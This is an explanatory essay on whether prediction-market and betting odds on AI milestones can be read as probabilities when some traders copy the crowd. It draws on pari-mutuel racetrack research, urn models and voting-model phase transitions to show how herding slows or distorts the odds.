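# Can betting odds on AI milestones be read as probabilities when part of the crowd follows the odds?

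## Pari-mutuel odds, market prices and what "true probability" can mean

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, and readers commonly take a contract's price as the probability of the event. Traders now regularly bet on artificial intelligence. The Taipei journalist 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, reported that in mid-October 2026 traders on the platform Polymarket priced Google at 70% to have the best AI model at the end of that month, with Anthropic at 23% and OpenAI below 1%. Some of these traders may know something about the laboratories or have studied the benchmarks, while others may just see that Google is ahead and buy Google. The longest-running research on how to interpret such prices comes from racetracks, where the bettors' own money sets the odds and everyone can watch the odds move before betting.

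### The racetrack pool

Racetracks commonly use a pari-mutuel market, a betting pool in which the winners divide all the stakes, less the operator's cut. Suppose the pool for a three-horse race holds 1,000 units, with 400 staked on horse A, 350 on B and 250 on C. If the operator keeps 20%, 800 units remain for those who backed the winner. If A wins, the 800 units are divided among 400 units of stakes, so each unit staked on A returns 2 units, including the original stake.

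| Horse | Units staked | Payout per unit | 1 ÷ payout | Win share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 2.00 | 50.0% | 40% |
| B | 350 | 2.29 | 43.75% | 35% |
| C | 250 | 3.20 | 31.25% | 25% |

The last column is the win share (z), the fraction of the pool bet on one outcome, which is usually read as that outcome's implied probability. If the pool holds V units, with V<sub>i</sub> of them on horse i, and the operator takes a fraction t, the payout per unit bet is (1 − t)V / V<sub>i</sub>. *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Whelan, 2026) shows how to calculate the win shares when only the odds are public. The inverse payouts above add up to 125% because of the operator's cut, and dividing each of them by 1.25 gives the win shares.

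Because of the cut, a bettor must also believe that a horse's chance of winning is higher than its win share to expect to break even. At a payout of 2.0, a bet on A breaks even only if A wins half the time, although A's win share is 40%. Someone who puts A's chance at 45% thinks the crowd underrates the horse but still expects to get back only 0.90 for every unit staked. In general, for a win share z and a cut t, the break-even probability is z / (1 − t).

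These rules don't require a horse's win share to match its chance of winning. The share measures only how much of the money was bet on that horse. Whelan remarks that it would be something of a coincidence if the two agreed, so only evidence can show whether they do.

Bettors in a pool also don't know the payout when they place their bets. Suppose another 200 units are bet on A after the board has shown 2.0. The pool is now 1,200, the winners' part is 960, and A pays 1.6 to early and late backers alike. Operators post provisional odds and may refresh them every 30 or 45 seconds, but heavy late betting can still move them. People who follow the crowd onto A thus lower the payout for themselves and everyone else who backed it. Experimenters have tested how much such payoff rules change herding.

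### How the AI venues arrive at a number

None of the main venues for AI questions now runs its yes-or-no questions as a pari-mutuel pool. Polymarket and the US exchange Kalshi use order books, Manifold uses an automated market maker, and Metaculus collects forecasts without stakes. Applying racetrack results to these venues therefore requires an argument that the results still hold despite the differences in mechanism.

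In an order book, traders post offers to buy or sell shares that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest ask. With a best bid of 34 cents and a best ask of 40, the site shows 37%, even though a buyer would pay 40 and a seller would get 34. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the last traded price instead, which may be old. The platform creates new shares in pairs. When one trader offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, it takes their combined dollar and issues one share of each.

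Kalshi pairs its users in the same way. Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?* gives the example of two people who both believe the chance is 60%, so Yes costs 60 cents and No costs 40. The example is odd because two people who agree on 60% have nothing to gain from trading with each other at that price. Ordinarily, the Yes buyer thinks the chance is above 60% and the No buyer thinks it is below. The price lies between their beliefs, but it isn't calculated by averaging them.

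The midpoint also doesn't reflect how much money is on each side. In a sample book from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, buyers bid for 75,000 Yes contracts at 71 cents while sellers offer 5,010 at 74. The midpoint would be 72.5 cents whatever the quantities, and about $3,700 would buy all the contracts offered at 74. In thin markets, the book is also a poor sample of opinion because traders with moderate beliefs often leave no visible order, as Hassoun points out in a thesis on forecasting.

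On Manifold, people bet play money, and a program takes the other side of every trade. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, the program adjusts the probability after each bet and fixes the payout at purchase, so 100 Yes shares always return 100 units if the answer is yes. The simplest version starts with equal stocks of Yes and No shares, such as 100 of each, and keeps their product constant. If someone bets 50 units on Yes, the program adds 50 shares to each stock, then gives the bettor Yes shares until the product is back at 10,000. That leaves 66.7 Yes shares and 150 No shares. The displayed probability is the No stock divided by the total, so, ignoring fees, this single bet raises it from 50% to 69%. With starting stocks of 1,000 shares each, the same bet would raise it to only about 52%.

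Manifold's yes-or-no markets worked more like racetrack betting until March 2022. They used a "dynamic pari-mutuel" system, in which later bets could still change what earlier shares would pay. Even then, the displayed probability differed from the win share. Grugett, in *A brief technical overview of Manifold Markets’ Dynamic Parimutuel (DPM) betting system*, gives it as y² / (y² + n²), where y and n are the outstanding Yes and No shares, so 60 Yes shares and 40 No shares would have appeared as 69%.

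Metaculus asks its users directly for a probability. Its headline figure is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. In an example from Metaculus, three forecasters at 80%, 60% and 20% produce a figure of 60%, which drops to 50% when the middle forecaster withdraws, even though nobody has changed their mind. Forecasters earn scores instead of money, and a badly chosen scoring formula can reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes 80% would then expect 0.68 points for answering 80% and 0.80 for answering 100%.

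Metaculus also tries to limit copying by hiding the crowd's forecast for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts do not anchor the rest. An order book cannot easily do this, since traders need a price to trade at. Once the crowd's forecast is visible, forecasters can easily copy it, and doing so is a fairly sensible way to earn points because the crowd's median is often more accurate than any individual forecaster.

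In all these venues, as at the racetrack, people can usually see the current odds or price before they bet. The venues differ in the terms they offer someone who disagrees with the crowd. A Polymarket trader who thinks 70 cents is too high for Yes can buy No at about 30 cents. Later trades don't change the cost or the payout, and the trader can sell early. A bettor who opposes the crowd in a pari-mutuel pool gets the closing odds, which improve if the herd keeps growing and worsen if others join the opposition. A finding about how effectively informed bettors correct a herd in one setting may well not hold in the other.

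### What event the number is about

A milestone question asks whether AI will reach a stated capability, score or release by a stated date, and its resolution rules decide what counts. FrontierMath is a set of 350 original problems in advanced mathematics, many of which could take a specialist hours or days. Polymarket's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* (2025) pays out if a state-of-the-art model scores 90% or more by the end of 31 December 2026, Eastern time. The main source for settling the market is Epoch AI, the research group that evaluates models on the benchmark, but a consensus of credible reporting may also be used. In mid-May 2026 the price was 23%, on $66,253 of trading.

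The rule doesn't specify which set of problems the 90% applies to. The published accuracy series that Our World in Data (2026) reproduces covers only the 300 problems in the first three difficulty tiers, where 270 correct answers would be enough. Over all 350 problems, including the 50 hardest, the threshold would be 315. In May, an Epoch AI review used GPT-5.5 to look for mistakes in the benchmark and flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The 23% therefore reflects uncertainty about how the question will be resolved as well as whether AI can solve the problems, and a trader could be sure about the second but not the first.

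Kalshi has a contract on when OpenAI will achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that matches people across most intellectual work. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, with OpenAI itself as the source for confirming the outcome. In spring 2026 the prices were 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. These are forecasts of when OpenAI will declare that it has AGI, and the company has its own reasons to declare it or keep quiet.

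*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020), a question on Metaculus, asks for a date instead of a yes or no. In late October 2025, the estimate from some 1,700 forecasters was 17 October 2027. The criteria, in a copy credited to Our World in Data (2023), require a single integrated system that can, among other things, learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms on less than 100 hours of play. The question settles when someone demonstrates such a system directly, or when its developers state confidently and credibly that a system they already have could meet the criteria. A laboratory could therefore have a capable system for months before the question settles, if nobody demonstrates it or vouches for it.

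### Three things "true probability" can mean

For a racehorse, the true probability (q) is in practice a frequency. Whelan recounts that in 1949 the psychologist Richard Griffith grouped horses with similar odds and compared each group's implied probability with how often its horses won. The two were close, although favourites won somewhat more often than their odds implied and outsiders less often. The method works because there are thousands of races and one group of 5-to-1 horses is much like another.

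AI milestones offer nothing comparable, and it is hard to say which events would count as similar. The earlier Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved No. The Polymarket question could be placed in either of two classes, neither obviously wrong. Classing it under "very high scores on FrontierMath by the end of the year" leaves the Metaculus question as the only past case and gives a frequency of zero, while classing it under "benchmarks that models eventually mastered" gives a much higher frequency.

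When people call a single forecast right or wrong, they usually take the true probability to be the best forecast anyone could make from all the available information. Metaculus gives the examples of a coin flip and a close horse race, where nobody can predict the outcome accurately but people can still get the odds right. For AI, the difficulty is deciding whose information counts. An engineer who has seen an unreleased model's test results may be nearly certain about a question on which an outsider's best forecast is 70%, and both can be reasoning well. When the event is a company's own announcement, the people who decide whether to make it have an even greater advantage.

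A third candidate is the average informed belief (m), the mean probability among people who bet on their own knowledge or analysis. A market price can differ widely from an estimate of m, as a Kalshi contract on coding ability shows. The contract pays out on the company whose model leads the coding table of the benchmark site LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic's contract cost nearly 60 cents, while a panel of eight experts gave the company a median of 35.0% and put OpenAI slightly ahead at 36.7%. If the panel is a fair sample of informed opinion, the price overstated m by about 25 points. But the eight panellists may know less than the traders, and we can't tell from the two figures alone which group was better informed.

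If a company without a contract tops the table, all nine contracts expire worthless. The panel put the chance of this at 9.5%, so by its estimate fair prices would add up to about 90 cents. Converting those prices into probabilities by scaling them up to a full dollar, as one does with racetrack odds, would overstate every company's chance.

Average informed belief can be wrong, for instance when every analyst relies on the same misleading leak. The odds in a betting pool can also be wrong when the typical bettor's belief is right. Whelan describes a 1977 argument by the economist Mukhtar Ali in which the bettors' median belief about the favourite's chance is correct, but the odds still understate it.

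### Settled, calibrated, or merely in the right order

Odds converge when they settle on a stable value. Anyone can see this while a question is still open, so people can easily mistake a steady price for an accurate one. A price can stay at 70% for weeks because traders have taken all the evidence into account, or because they are all basing their bets on the current price.

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Under the definition in Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, events forecast at 70% should happen roughly 70% of the time. Checking this takes many settled questions, because no single outcome can show that a 70% forecast was wrong. A good record also applies only to the kind of event specified in the rules. Asterisk (2026) noted in a study of prediction markets that Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI models settle by Arena,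 a ranking based on users' votes. Perfect calibration on those contracts would therefore show skill at forecasting users' votes.

Calibration is also separate from the ability to rank likely events above unlikely ones. If 50 of 100 milestone questions come true, a forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't rank any question above another. A second forecaster who gives 60% to each of the 50 that come true and 40% to each of the rest ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated, since the events given 60% always happen. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second 0.16. For this reason, Asterisk measured calibration error and Brier scores separately.

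### Informed bettors and herders

An informed bettor, called an "independent voter" or "fundamentalist" in some papers, acts on private knowledge or analysis. A herder follows the current odds or earlier bets and adds no information. The informed share (r) and the herding share (h) are the fractions of bets of each kind, so r + h = 1. The labels describe bets more than people, since the same trader may study one question closely and follow the price on the next. Herding can be reasonable, as when someone buys because a rising price suggests that others know something.

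Suppose a pool holds 100 equal bets on a milestone, 70 of them on Yes. If all the bettors are informed, they favour Yes by 70 to 30. Now suppose 40 of the 100 are herders. Under proportional copying, a herder backs each outcome with a probability equal to its current win share, so about 28 of the 40 choose Yes. That leaves 42 of the 60 informed bets on Yes, which is still 70%. Under majority copying, herders back the favourite more often than its win share. In the extreme case, all 40 choose Yes and the informed bets are split 30 to 30. A final win share of 70% is therefore consistent with either a clear informed majority or an even split, and cannot by itself distinguish them. Even proportional copying preserves the informed share only on average, because a chance run of early Yes bets raises the share that every later herder copies.

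## How herding changes the path of the odds in theory

When a chance run of early bets skews the odds, only informed bettors can correct them. *Phase transition and information cascade in a voting model* (Hisakado and Mori, 2009) calculates how long this takes in a two-candidate election where people vote one at a time and can see the running count. *Component Ratios of Independent and Herding Betters in a Racetrack Betting Market* (Mori and Hisakado, 2010) applies the same rule to horse-race betting, and *Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process for Horse Race Betting* (Sugawara and Mori, 2025) turns it into an equation for how the odds move.

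### The next bet

Suppose a pool already holds n equal bets, and z is the share of them on Yes. With probability r the next bettor is informed and backs Yes with probability m. Otherwise the next bettor is a herder, who under proportional copying backs Yes with probability z. The chance that the next bet goes on Yes is therefore

r·m + (1 − r)·z.

Take m = 70% and r = 0.25, and suppose that chance has left Yes at only 50% after 100 bets. The next bet goes on Yes with probability 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 50% = 55%. This is above the current share, so the share rises on average, but only slightly, because the new bet is one of 101. The expected change is r(m − z)/(n + 1), or about 0.05 of a percentage point. If every bettor were informed, it would be four times as large.

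The share of Yes bets, z, stops drifting only where it equals the chance that the next bet is Yes, which is r·m + (1 − r)·z. That requires r(m − z) = 0, so if any bettors are informed (r > 0), the share can settle only at z = m. Proportional copying therefore slows the odds' convergence but doesn't bias their limit. In principle, the odds will reach the right value given enough bets, even if only one bettor in a hundred is informed.

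The odds go to the average informed belief, m, which the formula does not tie to the true probability, q. If m is 70% while q is 40%, the odds go to 70%, and a larger informed share only gets them there sooner. In the racetrack papers, the link between m and q is an assumption. Sugawara and Mori take a horse's final share of the votes to be its objective chance of winning. Mori and Hisakado assume that informed bettors divide in proportion to the horses' true chances, which they themselves call unrealistic.

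Another oddity of the formula is that informed bettors who give Yes a 70% chance back it only seven times in ten, even when the odds stand at 50% and they ought to back it every time. Mori and Hisakado address this by having informed bettors back Yes with probability m + λ(m − z), where λ measures how strongly they respond to mispricing. Collecting the terms gives the original formula with the informed share multiplied by 1 + λ. If 20% of bettors are informed and λ is 1, the odds move as though 40% were. A value of r inferred from the movement of odds therefore measures corrective pressure, and the actual share of informed bettors may be smaller than r.

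Sugawara and Mori mention a further complication but set it aside. Informed bettors differ in their estimates and in their appetite for risk, so the fraction of them who back a horse falls as its share rises. The odds then settle where that fraction equals the share, which may differ from the bettors' mean belief. The simple formula fixes the fraction at m, so this problem does not arise.

Proportional copying has a rationale at a racetrack, because a bettor who splits a stake in proportion to the win shares gets the same amount back whichever horse wins. In the three-horse pool described earlier, 100 units split 40, 35 and 25 return 80 units in every case. Sugawara and Mori therefore describe the herder's rule as one that limits the worst possible loss, although not betting would avoid the loss entirely.

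### How slowly an early error fades

Each new bet multiplies the expected gap between z and m by 1 − r/(n + 1). Over many bets, the expected gap therefore shrinks in proportion to n<sup>−r</sup>, so it halves each time the pool grows by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>.

| Informed share (r) | Growth of the pool that halves an early gap | How the squared error falls in a large pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1/n |
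| 0.75 | 2.5 times | 1/n |
| 0.5 | 4 times | (log n)/n |
| 0.25 | 16 times | n<sup>−0.5</sup> |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | n<sup>−0.2</sup> |

The pool in the earlier example stood 20 points too low after 100 bets. If everyone is informed, the expected gap falls to 10 points after 200 bets and 5 points after 400. With r = 0.25, it takes 1,600 bets to fall to 10 points and 25,600 to fall to 5. With r = 0.1, it takes 102,400 bets to fall to 10 points.

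The last column instead describes the average squared distance between z and m over many possible histories of the same pool. Ordinary chance contributes to this distance, since even a pool of purely informed bettors has a squared error of m(1 − m)/n, like any sample of size n. What remains of early chance runs that herders have copied also contributes. Since the gap shrinks as n<sup>−r</sup>, its square shrinks as n<sup>−2r</sup>.

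The error eventually falls at the rate of whichever of these shrinks more slowly. When r is above one half, the effect of the copied runs shrinks faster than 1/n, so the error falls at the same rate as in an all-informed pool. When r is below one half, that effect shrinks more slowly than the ordinary noise, and the error falls only as n<sup>−2r</sup>. When r is exactly one half, the rate includes a logarithm. Hisakado and Mori call this change a phase transition, the physicist's term for an abrupt change in behaviour such as water freezing. The odds still converge to m on both sides of the transition, but at different speeds.

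When r is above one half, the squared error shrinks at the same rate as in an all-informed pool but is larger by a factor of about 1/(2r − 1), so at r = 0.75 it is about twice as large at every stage. In a pool of moderate size, neither contribution may dominate yet. Sugawara and Mori warn that the observed rate then depends on the sizes of both, which makes it hard to estimate r from the slope of a single curve.

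The threshold disappears if informed bettors are unanimous (m is 100%), because there is no disagreement among them to generate fresh noise. Hisakado and Mori find that herders then slow the odds smoothly, in proportion to their number. The slowing can be large. Suppose a pool starts with one bet on each side, and a quarter of all later bettors are informed and back Yes. After 20,000 bets, No still has about 5% of the pool on average, although no informed bettor has chosen it since the opening bet.

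All this assumes that r stays constant. If the informed share changes as betting goes on, Sugawara and Mori show that how much of the gap remains depends on r added up over the logarithm of n, and so on the informed share in each doubling of the pool. Suppose 1,000 herders bet first and 1,000 informed bettors follow. The informed bettors halve the expected gap, just as they would have if the first 1,000 had also been informed but had by chance left the same gap. If informed people arrive in growing numbers, the squared error falls slowly at first and then much faster.

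### What a pool of copied bets is worth

Convergence rates are easier to judge when converted to sample sizes. If a pool of n bets has a squared error of m(1 − m)/k, it measures informed belief as accurately as k independent informed bets would. Below the threshold, k grows as n<sup>2r</sup>. At r = 0.25, which is close to Mori and Hisakado's estimate for Japanese races, k grows as the square root of n. Ignoring a constant factor, 200 bets are then as accurate as about 14 independent informed bets, and a pool of 300,000, roughly the average in the races that Sugawara and Mori studied, is as accurate as about 550.

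The constant depends on how the pool begins. If the first bettor is informed and everyone afterwards follows the formula, the variance can be calculated exactly, and the equivalent numbers of independent bets are lower, at about 7 and 240. Either way, the effective sample is much smaller than the number of bets. Around a belief of 70%, 200 independent bets would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, but if they are equivalent to only 14, the error is about 12 points. If 300,000 bets are equivalent to 550, the error is 2 points, which is decent, but a reader who treated them all as independent would expect less than a tenth of a point.

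In a small market on a milestone question, the number of independent judgments behind the price matters more than the price's long-run limit. A price of 70% that rests on 14 independent judgments is compatible with an average informed belief of 60% or 80%, even if every informed bettor is honest and no herder favours the leading outcome.

These speeds apply to betting pools, where old bets never leave and each new one moves the odds less than the last. In an order book, earlier trades do not make the price harder to move, and Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. In a crude model of such a venue, every new bet moves the displayed number 1% of the way towards Yes or No, however many came before. The expected gap then shrinks by the same fraction with each bet. Halving it takes about 69 bets if everyone is informed and about 277 at r = 0.25. That is four times as many bets, whereas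 a betting pool at r = 0.25 would have to grow 16-fold. The price in this model never quite settles. Around a belief of 70%, it typically wanders by about 3 points if every bet is informed and by 6 or 7 if three-quarters of the bets are copies.

### When everyone copies

With r = 0, there is no pull towards m and the pool becomes a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. A red ball corresponds to a Yes bet, and each draw corresponds to a herder who backs Yes with probability z.

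*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) explains that the proportion of red balls, which represents the odds in a market without any information, is certain to settle, but on a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every value between 0 and 100% is equally likely. In general, the limit follows a beta distribution whose shape depends on the starting balls. If the urn starts with seven red and three black, the limits average 70%, with a standard deviation of about 14 points.

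Suppose ten informed people place the first bets in a market, seven of them on Yes, and a million herders follow. The price jumps around at first and then stops moving, perhaps at 60% or at 85%. By then the price is extremely steady and the volume is large, but all of the price's information about the event comes from the first ten bets, and the herders have only added some noise.

Copying can't be detected from the record of bets, even though each herder's choice depended on the earlier ones. If we start again with one ball of each colour, the sequence red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The sequence red, black, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12, and so does black, red, red. The probability of a sequence depends only on how many balls of each colour it contains, a property called exchangeability.

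Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of Yes and No behaves like repeated tosses of one coin with a fixed but unknown bias. For the Pólya urn, the bias is the random value on which the proportion settles. Once we know that a market of pure herders has settled at 70%, its bets therefore look exactly like independent draws with a 70% chance of Yes, and a crowd of independent analysts with m = 70% would leave the same kind of record.

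Stable odds alone therefore don't prove that bettors have information about the outcome, and neither does a record of bets that passes every test of independence. If racetrack bettors only copied each other, the results over many races would show that the odds were unrelated to winning. A single AI question has only one outcome, so its odds can't be checked this way.

A few informed bets restore a fixed limit, but the odds can take a very long time to get near it. Alves and Rosales (2025), in *Friedman vs. Pólya*, study an urn in which most draws follow Pólya's rule and the rest follow Bernard Friedman's, which also adds balls of the colour not drawn. In their simulations, a Friedman draw adds one ball of each colour, so it acts like a pair of informed bets, one on Yes and one on No. They prove that the proportion of each colour approaches one half for any positive share of Friedman draws.

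With a share of 5%, their simulated urns were still concentrating "very slowly" after 20 million draws. Each Friedman draw adds two balls, so a 5% share corresponds to an r of about 0.095 in the herding formula. Concentration is slow because, at that r, a typical gap after 20 million draws is still about 42% of its size after 2,000.

Pemantle gives a more extreme case that surprises many people. Each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, yet the proportion still tends to one half. Here r is about 0.002, and halving an early gap would take more than 10<sup>150</sup> times as many draws, so the limit has no practical bearing on a market that closes on a set date.

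### When herders back the leader

Proportional copying is a mild form of herding, since a herder who sees Yes at 60% still backs No four times in ten. Hisakado and Mori (2011), in *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model*, replace these herders with ones who always back the side that is ahead and toss a coin when the sides are level. This extreme form of majority copying changes where the odds end up.

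Suppose informed bettors give outcome A a 70% chance on average, and let h be the share of bettors who herd. While A leads, every herder backs it, so the next bet goes on A with probability 0.7(1 − h) + h. While A trails, only informed bettors back it, so the probability is 0.7(1 − h). In each case, A's share of the bets drifts towards that probability.

The second number is a resting point only if it is below 50%, because otherwise A would catch up, take the lead and attract all the herders. This requires 0.7(1 − h) < 0.5, so h must be greater than 2/7, or about 29%. For any belief m above one half, h must be greater than 1 − 1/(2m).

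| Herding share (h) | Resting point if A leads | Resting point if A trails | Chance of ending with A behind, from an even start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | none | 0 |
| 20% | 76% | none | 0 |
| 50% | 85% | 35% | 27% |
| 80% | 94% | 14% | 43% |

None of the pools with herders settles at 70%. When the right side leads, the herders exaggerate its support, even if there are too few of them to make the pool settle on the wrong side. At h = 50% the odds end at 85% or 35%, and neither figure directly shows the underlying 70%. A reader who knew h and knew that herders always back the leader could recover it by calculating (85 − 50)/50 or 35/50, but in practice nobody knows either of these things that precisely.

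The last column comes from Hisakado and Mori's exact formulas, and treating A's lead as a random walk gives the same result. At h = 50%, the first bet has a 60% chance of going on A. If A is one bet ahead, 85% of bets go on A, so the other side has only an 18% chance of ever drawing level. If A is one bet behind, it has a 54% chance of drawing level. Together, these probabilities give A a 73% chance of eventually taking a permanent lead. A single informed bettor backs A 70% of the time, so the whole crowd is only slightly better at picking the favourite than one informed bettor.

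Early luck accounts for nearly all of this. If A falls five bets behind at h = 50%, it has about a 3% chance of ending up ahead, no matter how many informed bettors come later and favour it by 70 to 30. Under proportional copying, the same deficit would certainly fade, though slowly.

The threshold is also lower on contested questions. If informed bettors are unanimous, a wrong resting point requires herders to be a majority. It requires h above 44% when informed bettors favour A by 90 to 10, above 17% at 60 to 40, and above 9% at 55 to 45. So the fewest leader-followers can move the odds to a wrong resting point on the questions where informed people disagree most, which are presumably also the ones where readers most want help from a market.

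In the same paper, Hisakado and Mori show that the effect of herding also depends on how many earlier votes herders can see. Herders who see one or two votes never create a wrong resting point, and they are right as often as informed voters. With three votes and an informed belief of 60%, simulations put the threshold near h = 74%, compared with 17% when herders see the full count. At the same belief, the average share of correct votes was highest when herders saw 21 earlier votes rather than all of them. Seeing the full count makes herders agree with each other, which is useful only when they are right.

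People may also follow a few prominent bettors instead of the tally. In *Information cascade on networks and phase transitions*, Hisakado, Nakayama and Mori (2024) have each herder copy the majority of a fixed number of earlier voters, chosen either at random or according to how often others have already picked them. The threshold is the same in both cases. Popular voters change the size of the jump from right to wrong and how fast the crowd settles, and the crowd does better when nobody has a large following. The wrong resting point disappears only when herders look strictly at the most recent voters.

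### Between the two kinds of copying

Real herders probably fall somewhere between copying the tally proportionally and always backing the leader, as participants did in the quiz experiment reported in *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment* (Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi, 2011). *Two kinds of Phase transitions in a Voting model* (Hisakado and Mori, 2012) models such herders with an S-shaped rule, in which a herder backs Yes with probability ½[1 + tanh λ(z − ½)]. Here λ measures how sharply herders respond to the tally and is unrelated to the λ used above for informed bettors. At λ = 2 the rule is close to proportional copying when the two sides are nearly level, and as λ grows it approaches always backing the leader. At λ = 4, a herder who sees Yes at 60% backs it 69% of the time.

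As herders of this sort become more common, two separate problems appear. The odds can settle more slowly, and they can settle at more than one value. Suppose λ = 4 and informed bettors are evenly divided. Up to h = 25%, the odds settle at 50% at the normal speed. Between h = 25% and h = 50%, they still settle at 50%, but more slowly than they would with independent bets. Above h = 50%, the single resting point splits in two, and the pool ends up leaning towards Yes or No by chance. The odds continue to settle slowly until h reaches roughly two-thirds, where normal speed returns.

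The general rule behind these numbers is that errors near a resting point fade at the normal rate of 1/n if a one-percentage-point rise in the Yes share raises the chance of another Yes bet by less than half a point. Under proportional copying, the chance rises by 1 − r points, which is why the threshold is one half. Herders who always back the leader don't respond to small changes in its lead, so the chance doesn't rise, and their pools settle at the normal rate on whichever resting point they are approaching.

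The speed at which the odds settle is therefore an unreliable guide to their accuracy. Slow-moving odds are still approaching the average informed belief if the herd is made up of proportional copiers, while odds that settle quickly and stay there may have settled on the wrong side if it is made up of leader-followers.

Herders can become leader-followers without being lazy or foolish. In an appendix, Hisakado and Mori derive the S-shaped rule from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Their herder has no private information, thinks the two sides equally likely at first, and treats every earlier vote as an independent opinion that is right slightly more often than not. If each vote is right 55% of the time and 6 of 10 votes are for Yes, the herder should give Yes a 60% chance. If 60 of 100 votes are for Yes, the herder should give it a 98% chance, although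 the share of Yes votes is the same.

This herder backs the leader more confidently as the number of bets grows. The herder's only mistake is to assume that the earlier votes were independent. If many were copies, the 100 votes might carry only as much information as ten independent ones, and 60% would have been more accurate. A trader who trusts a busy market more than a quiet one at the same price may be making the same mistake.

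### Why so many people might herd

So far the share of people who herd has been taken as given. In *Phase coexistence in a forecasting game*, Curty and Marsili let people choose whether to herd. Each of N people has to forecast an event with two possible outcomes and cares only about being right. They can look for private information, which gives the right answer with probability p, somewhat above one half. Or they can herd, which means asking a random group of others and adopting the majority's forecast. Nobody can do both, because each is assumed to take time or money. Herders who ask other herders may have to revise their forecasts, and this continues until no forecast changes.

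Herding works well when few people do it. If each informed person is right with probability p = 55%, a lone herder who polls 11 of them is right with probability 63%. As more people herd, herders at first become even more accurate, because the groups they poll include other herders, who forecast better than informed people. People who notice this have good reason to stop collecting information.

Past a certain herding share, a second stable state appears, for the same reason as in the voting model. In this state, most herders are wrong. Hisakado and Mori point out that the two models have the same equations if one ignores chance fluctuations. Past that share, the herders' average accuracy falls as their number grows. People keep switching to herding until that average falls to p, when neither choice is better.

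By then almost nobody is looking for information. Curty and Marsili find that the informed fraction shrinks as 1/√N, which would leave on the order of 100 informed people in a population of 10,000. Nearly everyone gives the same forecast, and it is wrong with probability 1 − p, or 45% in this example, so the crowd is only as accurate as one informed person. If all 10,000 had relied on their own information, the majority would have been right practically every time, but no individual can do better by acting differently.

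If people differ in skill, those who can beat the average herder rely on their own information and the rest herd. The crowd becomes more accurate as skilled people become more common, but in a large population the fraction who use their own information still falls towards zero, and the crowd as a whole can still be wrong. Simulated players reached much the same state without calculating an equilibrium, just by tracking which strategy had worked better for them.

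Curty and Marsili extend the game to forecasts of a quantity, which is closer to a question that asks for a date. The forecasts are then five to ten times closer to one another than to the outcome, so a narrow spread can go with a large error. An earlier survey of company earnings forecasts from 1987 to 2004 found a similar ratio among professional analysts.

How much people herd depends on how knowledge is distributed among them. In *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?*, Gualdi and De Martino (2009) model people who repeatedly forecast a number and learn from their results. Errors were about five times the spread of forecasts when ability was most unevenly distributed, and roughly equal to it when most people were similarly good or similarly bad. In the uneven case, shorter memories and some randomness in people's choices reduced herding. A small reward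 for herding increased it, and in a well-informed population was enough to make nearly everyone copy. A small cost of gathering information has the same effect.

The game has no prices, which limits how well it applies to betting. It is closest to a forecasting platform without stakes, where a popular answer costs no more than an unpopular one. In a betting pool, the payout on an outcome falls as more of the money is bet on it. Suppose 95% of the money is on Yes, the operator keeps 20%, and the crowd is known to be right only 55% of the time. A winning bet on No would pay 16 units per unit staked. An informed bettor whose own evidence points to No would put its chance at 50% and expect to get back 8 units per unit staked. Even a bettor whose evidence agreed with the crowd would give No a 40% chance and expect 6.4. Anyone who understood the situation would bet on No, whatever their own information,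 until the payout had fallen a long way.

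## What final odds reveal about bettors' beliefs

When bettors think a horse's payout is generous for its chances, they bet on it, which lowers the payout. The betting is balanced when no bettor would rather move money to another horse. In 1959, Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proved that for any set of beliefs and budgets, there is exactly one balanced split of the total money across the horses, as long as every horse has at least one bettor who thinks it could win. They assumed that bettors use the odds only to find the best value and never to revise their beliefs.

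A bettor can measure a horse's value by dividing their own probability that it will win by its share of the win pool. The operator's cut reduces every payout in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the choice of horse. *Obtaining Consensus Probability Distributions and the Pari-Mutual Method* (Patz and Picur, 1975) works through a race with three equally rich bettors.

| | Horse 1 | Horse 2 | Horse 3 | Backs |
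|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor A's belief | 50% | 50% | 0% | Horse 2 |
| Bettor B's belief | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% | Horse 1 |
| Bettor C's belief | 60% | 20% | 20% | Horses 1 and 3 |
| Average belief | 62% | 28% | 11% | |
| Final win share | 50% | 33% | 17% | |

A thinks horses 1 and 2 are equally likely to win but puts everything on horse 2, because it pays more. C finds horses 1 and 3 equally good value and splits the stake between them. The final shares are a consensus weighted by money, so doubling B's budget would have the same effect as adding another bettor with B's beliefs. But the shares differ from the bettors' average beliefs, since horse 1 attracts only 50% of the money although the bettors on average give it a 62% chance.

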